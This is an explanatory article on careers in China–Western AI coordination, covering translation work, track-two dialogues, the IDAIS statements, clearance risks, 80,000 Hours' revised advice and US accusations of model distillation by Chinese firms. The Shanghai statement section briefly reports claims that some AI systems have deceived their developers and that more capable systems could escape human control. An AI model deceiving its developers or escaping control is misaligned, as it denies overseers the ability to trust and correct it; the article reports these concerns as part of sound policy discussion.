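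**Translators** correct an imbalance that Ding has pointed out: Chinese readers quickly get translations of Western reporting on AI, while English readers see little of what appears in Chinese. CSET and Stanford University's DigiChina project also translate Chinese documents. Native Mandarin speakers can help with translations into Chinese by advising publishers, as some did for the Chinese edition of *Human Compatible*, Stuart Russell's book on AI risk. Full-time translation jobs are scarce.

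80,000 Hours learned from its own mistakes why such advisers are useful. An early Chinese name for effective altruism suggested great self-sacrifice and sounded like a foreign political ideology. One possible term for "existential risk", 生存危机, differs by one character from the Chinese title of the video game *Resident Evil*. Software could translate these phrases correctly and still give Chinese readers the wrong impression.

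This field has no standard career path. Ding became interested in China through school debating, worked at the US State Department and in Hong Kong's legislature, and then answered an advertisement for interns, preferably Mandarin speakers. He called his route a series of lucky opportunities and doubted that others could copy it. He was more confident that others could use his method and fill a similar gap by regularly translating the best Chinese writing on another subject, such as cybersecurity or foreign policy. He had also tried a podcast aimed at about 50 government officials with a strong interest in AI policy, and thought even so small an audience could be worth the effort.

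### How track-two dialogues work

In track-two dialogues, people who hold no government office discuss a problem their governments also face. They may be academics, company staff or retired officials who still know the people in power. Diplomats call a meeting track 1.5 if serving officials also take part, and track one if governments negotiate directly, as the United States and China now do on AI.

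The written advice says very little about unofficial dialogue. The AI review mentions in one sentence that think tanks may lead or join such dialogues, which can build trust and understanding. Huang gave a much fuller account near the end of his 2024 interview with 80,000 Hours. He was helping to run a US–China dialogue on AI at the time, though he would not discuss it.

Governments do not usually start these meetings, according to Huang. The Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, had by then spent four or five years discussing military AI with Chinese counterparts, including how to define it. The Safe AI Forum, another organiser, brings together scientists and AI developers from China, Britain and the United States.

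Huang described several ways the talks could affect policy. Academics can spread ideas to colleagues who advise their own governments. He thought this could matter a lot in China, where officials borrowed from Western documents when drafting AI rules and few had time to study safety in depth. Former officials can work out the details of a narrow proposal before governments take it up. At the simplest, meetings between senior people may help each side learn whom to call in a crisis.

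A think tank could, for example, invite engineers and retired officials from both countries to test a draft of a shared definition of a serious AI incident against real cases. The participants would then show the draft to former colleagues in government, some of whom might attend the next meeting. If neither side objected, negotiators could start from a text that people in both governments already understood. The idea could fail at any of these stages, and the public would probably never hear about it.

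### The Shanghai statement

The International Dialogues on AI Safety are the best-known example. Four computer scientists started them in October 2023: Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin of Tsinghua, Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal and Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley. The Safe AI Forum organises them with local partners. In 2024, participants proposed red lines for AI development at a meeting in Beijing and called AI safety a global public good at one in Venice, according to the Dialogues' *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks*.

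The Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute and the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory helped to host the fourth meeting in Shanghai on 22–25 July 2025. In their statement, the participants agreed that AI was quickly approaching human intelligence and might surpass it, and that some systems had already deceived their developers. They concluded that more capable systems could escape human control or help criminals cause a catastrophe. The Chinese news site Huanqiu reported that the statement was the first in the series to call on governments and researchers to ensure that advanced AI stays aligned and under human control.

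Yao, Russell and Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and pioneer of neural networks, signed it in Shanghai, and Bengio took part remotely. More than 20 experts signed with Hinton, according to Yicai Global's *'AI Godfather' Geoffrey Hinton Warns About AI Takeover Risks at WAIC*, but none of the signatories could make commitments for a government.

The scientists could hardly have inspired China's call for international governance of AI, because China made it before they had met more than once. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a collection of official statements, shows that the foreign ministry called for such governance in October 2023, the month of the first dialogue. The timing of the later meeting may still suggest some influence. Premier Li Qiang opened China's main AI conference in the same city the day after the meeting ended, as Concordia AI's *Special Edition*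 (2025) describes, and that month China repeated its call for a widely accepted framework for AI safety. The scientists may have helped to keep loss of control on the agenda, but similar wording is not enough to prove that they did.

Developments since then do not settle the matter. In July 2026, Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* found that the two governments' positions were moving apart, but two months later the governments agreed to set up their channel for AI incidents. Brookings wrote the analysis for a closed meeting whose participants may not reveal who said what, and under such rules even a successful dialogue leaves little evidence.

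Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* compares the series to the Pugwash conferences, where Western and Soviet scientists discussed nuclear weapons and influenced later arms-control treaties. Pugwash began in 1957 and the first treaty limiting nuclear tests came in 1963, so three years without visible results is weak evidence that the series has failed. The comparison is less reassuring if AI advances too quickly to wait six years.

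One objection to these talks is that they reach only people who already agree. Yao signed the statements from all of the first three meetings, according to FAR.AI's *International Dialogues on AI Safety*, and he, Bengio and Russell signed again in London in 2026. They needed little persuading. The Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* records that, at the 2023 meeting, Bengio wanted developers to show that their approach was safe before training a system, and Russell said that developers who could not show this should not build the system.

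The best reply is that the people who need convincing do not attend the meetings. An American official who suspects that Chinese talk of AI risk is propaganda may take it more seriously when Yao, one of China's most eminent computer scientists, signs a specific warning. This reply works only if the signatories can reach sceptics at home, which is easier for a retired minister than for most professors. It is also much harder to agree on what to do about a danger than to agree that it exists.

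Organisers can also choose subjects on which the two governments have similar interests. At the London meeting in April 2026, participants discussed cyberattacks and biological weapons. They warned that within a year, people with little technical skill would gain some of the hacking abilities of states, according to Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026). An official in Beijing or Washington can worry about such attacks without believing that AI will ever escape human control.

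Other meetings include people with more commercial reasons to disagree. Singapore's government organised a scientific exchange in May 2026, and the Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026) lists participants from Huawei and a Chinese ministry's think tank alongside Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Beginners will not be asked to sign such a document, but the organisers need staff who can choose and brief participants and check that the Chinese and English texts mean the same thing.

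## The risks, and how the advice has changed as tensions grew

A China specialist who makes a bad mistake can leave Chinese and Western experts less willing to talk to each other. Specialists can also lose a visa or a government job without making any mistakes, because officials on each side distrust people with close ties to the other.

### The case against outreach in China

80,000 Hours opposes broad outreach for effective altruism in China mainly because first impressions are hard to change. It learned this in Britain and the United States, where many people still think it mostly recommends earning to give, although it has often said this is usually not the best option. Old articles stay online, and few readers look for a correction.

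A bad start in China could do more harm. The government censors the media and is often wary of non-governmental groups that want grassroots change. If it blacklisted an organisation, 80,000 Hours thinks the setback would be almost irreversible.

Early translations also had unwanted associations. One brought to mind *Resident Evil*. The government might have viewed the first Chinese name for effective altruism, 有效利他主义, with suspicion because it ends in 主义, the equivalent of "-ism" in words such as "communism".

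Much of the English material was unsuitable for Chinese readers, however well it was translated. It promoted giving to charities in Africa, but Chinese donors seldom give abroad, and the government has banned foreign non-profits from raising money in China. 80,000 Hours suggests quoting Mozi, who argued for universal concern around 400 BCE, instead of the modern philosopher Peter Singer.

The danger of being blacklisted is a stronger reason for caution than the danger of a poor first impression, because a banned organisation may never get the chance to correct anything, whereas 80,000 Hours survived its early reputation in Britain. However, 80,000 Hours does not name a group that China has blacklisted for this kind of work, so readers cannot judge how likely a ban is. Keeping quiet also has a downside, since less careful people may introduce the same ideas first. That downside is probably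 small for AI safety, because Chinese scientists and officials already discuss loss of control in their own terms.

### Acting alone and helping a harmful project

In the AI review, 80,000 Hours warns against acting alone when one person's mistake could damage the whole field. For example, someone might send a Chinese ministry a half-finished proposal that colleagues had held back, and the ministry might then dismiss the idea for years.

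The danger grows with the number of people who could act. If ten people each have a 10 per cent chance of wrongly thinking the proposal is ready, and any of them can send it, the chance that somebody sends it too early is 65 per cent (1 − 0.9¹⁰). If six of the ten must agree first, the chance falls to about one in 6,800.

Those odds hold only if people make their mistakes independently. Members of a small movement read the same articles and trust the same experts, so consulting each other protects them less. 80,000 Hours also tells readers to avoid acting alone even when they think it is justified, which could let the most timid colleague block any action. The rule makes more sense for irreversible steps, such as publishing a dangerous finding, than for a private conversation.

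An agreement can also do harm even when everyone involved has been careful. 80,000 Hours asks readers to consider what harmful uses of AI might follow from a compromise they helped reach. Toner described a related problem to Wiblin and Harris (2019), in *Helen Toner on the new 30-person research group in DC*. She had worked on a 2018 report about the malicious use of AI, whose contributors wanted a text that people everywhere could support. Their definition of "malicious use" left out state surveillance. By 2019, she had seen how the Chinese government used AI in its surveillance of Muslims in Xinjiang, and she thought state surveillance would be much harder to leave out.

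A specialist drafting a joint statement on AI risks could face the same choice. Leaving out surveillance would make it easier for Beijing to sign, but might suggest that foreign experts find surveillance acceptable. 80,000 Hours recommends asking, among other questions, whether the same or worse would happen without the reader's involvement. A quick yes deserves suspicion, because people can use that answer to excuse almost anything.

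### Security clearance and time in China

Toner told Wiblin and Harris that one of the biggest concerns in a US security clearance application is close and continuing contact with foreign nationals. She believed some people had lived in China, let their contacts there lapse, and then shown that they had gone only to learn. She guessed the United States was too strict, since many officials who worked on China had spent little or no time there, but said this was hard to judge without seeing the classified evidence on spying.

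This conflicts with the advice to spend at least a year in China. In its coordination guide, 80,000 Hours itself warns that a background in China, and possibly even a visit, could exclude readers from some Western government jobs.

For someone applying for a government job, having spent a year in China may be a smaller problem than keeping friends there. An applicant can truthfully say that the year is over, but a specialist who works with Chinese experts needs to stay in touch with them. Toner suggested giving up these continuing friendships. Someone who follows 80,000 Hours' advice to build a network in China may therefore become more useful for coordination but less employable in government.

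Even testing whether the career suits someone carries some risk. The guide suggests studying in China for a month and offers possible help with funding. The skill profile repeats the suggestion but adds that spending significant time in China could close off government jobs. The claim about a mere visit has weak support, because 80,000 Hours says only that it has "been told" this. Toner's account suggests that a short trip with no lasting contacts would matter much less than a long stay.

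80,000 Hours also gives two pieces of evidence that time in China need not end a government career:

- The Boren Awards, which fund language study for Americans who hope to work for the federal government, listed China as a preferred destination.
- Matthew Pottinger worked in Beijing as a journalist for Reuters and *The Wall Street Journal* from 1998 to 2005, and became deputy national security adviser in 2019.

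Neither example is strong evidence about clearances today. The people who award scholarships do not decide clearances, and Pottinger had left Beijing 14 years before he took the post. 80,000 Hours expects someone who worked for a foreign news outlet to have less trouble than one who worked for an organisation tied to the Chinese government. Both examples also come from the older version of the review.

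A reader who wants a job that requires a security clearance could start with an intensive Chinese course at home, such as the one at Middlebury College in Vermont, where students promise to speak only Chinese. They could then ask people at the relevant agency about living in China before going. Toner also disliked the label "China specialist" and advised people to choose a narrower subject, such as the Chinese economy or military policy. A second kind of expertise would help someone who failed to get a clearance.

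Criticising China can make it harder to get access to the country. When Toner posted messages supporting the 2019 protests in Hong Kong, she thought they would probably reduce her chances of getting a Chinese visa. She decided to keep speaking out, partly because she did not expect to spend much of her career working with Chinese experts. Losing access would do more damage to the work of someone who organises dialogues in Beijing.

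### Vetting and sanctions

Chinese citizens face restrictions abroad and at home. 80,000 Hours says Britain has vetted Chinese applicants for postgraduate study in AI and other subjects with military uses since September 2020. It adds that studying abroad for more than six months may disqualify them from some public jobs in China. Its example is police work, so this may not affect many people interested in AI policy. 80,000 Hours carried both passages over from the older review, so applicants should check the current rules before choosing a degree.

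Think-tank staff can also lose access to China because of a dispute between governments. In March 2021, after the European Union and Britain imposed sanctions on Chinese officials, China sanctioned European politicians, academics and institutions, banning them from travelling to China or doing business there. One target was the Mercator Institute for China Studies (MERICS), which 80,000 Hours calls Europe's leading think tank on China.

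This dispute partly eased in April 2025, when China lifted its sanctions on members of the European Parliament, according to the German broadcaster DW. That does not prove that MERICS researchers can travel freely again, and researchers still have reasons to worry. In June 2026, MERICS staff and a fellow of the online magazine ChinaFile held a workshop on new risks for people who study China, according to ChinaFile's *Secure Research on and in China* (2026). The participants came from universities, companies, news organisations and think tanks, so the concern extends well beyond people who need a clearance.

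### What changed in the AI review

80,000 Hours dates its latest revision of the AI review to February 2026, although a copy stored that April still has the old text. The revised version was online by September. These are the main differences:

| Subject | Older text | Revised text | Likely reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese concern about AI | A survey of 49 Chinese researchers | Regulations, a government framework and the Shanghai statement | Newer facts |
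| Citizenship | Jobs in three groups by citizenship | A general answer on when citizenship matters, and a mention of the K visa | Newer facts |
| Chinese employers | Baidu, Tencent, Huawei and RealAI | The same four, plus DeepSeek, Alibaba's Qwen team, Moonshot, SenseTime and Z.ai | Newer facts |
| Harm from working at a Chinese AI company | Only a general warning about careers in this field | A warning that the work may speed up AI and worsen race dynamics | Probably the progress of Chinese companies |
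| US trade restrictions | No caution | Cautions about Z.ai, Huawei, SenseTime and the Beijing Academy of AI | Mostly tension |
| Ties to China | Warnings about clearances and Chinese researchers in the US | A further warning about jobs that need no clearance | Tension |

CSET reported the survey, which dated from early 2020. Of the 49 researchers, 71 per cent thought concern about AI safety in China was moderate, and only 6 per cent thought it was significant. Almost all (96 per cent) wanted international conventions and safeguards. 80,000 Hours concluded from this that the problem was "somewhat tractable". It now cites official Chinese measures and the scientists' statement instead, but its conclusion is the same. The new evidence is better, because a government's rules affect companies more directly than the opinions of 49 researchers do.

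The older text listed safety jobs in Chinese companies, university laboratories and think tanks as probably suited to people of Chinese citizenship or heritage. It also said foreigners generally needed two years of relevant experience for a Chinese work visa, or one year with certain master's degrees. The revised text is more encouraging about technical jobs and mentions the K visa. China was making it easier for foreigners to come, so rising tension does not explain this change. But an American who takes one of these jobs may find it harder to work for the US government later.

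The review, first published in 2022, recommended Huawei without mentioning that the United States had put the company under trade restrictions in 2019. 80,000 Hours now partly corrects this omission by warning that working for a restricted organisation could make it harder to get a security clearance or join sensitive projects with American partners.

80,000 Hours bases its warning about ties to China on a report from the law firm Nixon Peabody, which noticed a sharp increase in early 2025 in investigations of researchers with such ties. One firm's experience cannot show how common these investigations are. Still, 80,000 Hours advises Chinese readers to think carefully about the political situation before trying to become China analysts at American think tanks.

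The review still rates the path "Sometimes recommended" and gives the same four main arguments against it, including the likelihood of having little impact. Some of its facts are out of date. For example, it lists Google Brain among the leading AI laboratories, although Google merged it into DeepMind in 2023.

The coordination guide is more out of date. It opens with a Chinese AI plan from "last summer", meaning 2017, and 80,000 Hours still says there that no Chinese organisation explicitly works on long-term AI safety, although its AI review lists several groups that do safety research. The AI review is therefore a better starting point for readers who want to work on AI, even though the guide has the higher rating.

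### Should a safety researcher join Moonshot, Alibaba or DeepSeek?

A researcher who wants to make Chinese AI safer might consider Moonshot, Alibaba or DeepSeek, all on 80,000 Hours' list of employers. Besides improving the company's own models, the researcher might be able to publish results that other developers could use.

The work could also make the company more competitive. A method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably may prevent accidents, but it also makes the model easier to sell. Higher sales would give the company more money for the next model and its rivals more reason to hurry. 80,000 Hours says that most of the companies on its list have done some safety-related work, such as testing how well their models resist deliberate attempts to mislead them. This is weak evidence of concern about catastrophe, because any company that sells AI has a commercial reason to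 run such tests. 80,000 Hours also tells readers not to rely on a company's public promises and to talk to its staff if they can.

In September 2026, the American security agencies NSA, CISA and FBI gave applicants another reason to hesitate. Their *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) accused six Chinese companies, including these three, of copying American models on an industrial scale, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. Distillation means putting many questions to one model and training another on its answers. The agencies accept it as a legitimate research technique, but object to companies using disguised access to get around regional limits and break the American developers' terms of use.

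The accusations differ by company:

- **DeepSeek** began an organised campaign by late 2024, the agencies say, and used the answers to train its R1 and V3 models in reasoning, legal work and writing.
- **Moonshot** began by mid-2025 and took a significant amount of data from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3.
- **Alibaba** used Claude models and OpenAI's GPT-5 in late 2025 to improve its own models' software engineering and customer service.

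American companies had made similar accusations months earlier. According to the law and policy site Just Security, Anthropic said in February that DeepSeek, Moonshot and a third company, MiniMax, had used more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts for over 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic competes with these companies, but it can see its own account records, so its evidence deserves some weight. TechRadar reported that China's embassy in Washington denied the accusations.

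The agencies' account of DeepSeek contains an error in its dates. They say the company copied several models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but those models include GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025, months after R1. DeepSeek may have used them for later versions of V3. The mistake is a reason not to rely on every detail of the account, though it does not disprove the accusation.

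A safety researcher could easily become involved in the copying. According to the NSA, CISA and the FBI, several of the companies used American models to improve fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, the later stages of training that shape how a model behaves. Much alignment research focuses on these stages, so the researcher might have to work with copied answers. Just Security reported OpenAI's claim that DeepSeek employees had developed ways around OpenAI's access restrictions. An applicant should ask where the company gets its training data and whether safety staff can refuse to use some of it.

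The advisory tells American companies how to detect and disrupt copying, but it does not bar anyone from working for the three companies it accuses. 80,000 Hours does not include any of them in its examples of restricted companies. The researcher might still have to explain the job to a clearance officer or an American laboratory. TechRadar reported that the State Department had asked its diplomats to raise the copying with other governments, so the effects may reach beyond the United States.

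Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, argued in April that the abilities of copied models might not last as American companies got better at stopping distillation, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). If he is right, a company that depends on copying could fall behind. A safety researcher there would then do less to speed up the race but also have less influence over the most advanced models.

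The researcher could instead join Peking University's alignment group, and might still work with Alibaba without becoming its employee, but universities face restrictions too. In July 2026, the Pentagon added Fudan and Shanghai Jiao Tong universities to its list of problematic foreign institutions, according to *China fordert Ende der US-Sanktionen gegen chinesische Forschungseinrichtungen* (任, 2026), a report for a Chinese state news site. The list now has 130 institutions, 88 of them in China. 80,000 Hours' revised review recommends safety researchers at both Fudan and Shanghai Jiao Tong, with no caution about either university.

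The decision depends heavily on nationality. An American who may want to work in government should probably decline all three companies, because they could lose a lot and could do safety research elsewhere. A Chinese citizen cannot get an American clearance anyway, and probably has a better chance of reaching a senior post in a Chinese company. The job could be worth taking for them if the managers already care about catastrophic risks and let safety staff publish their work and object to a release.
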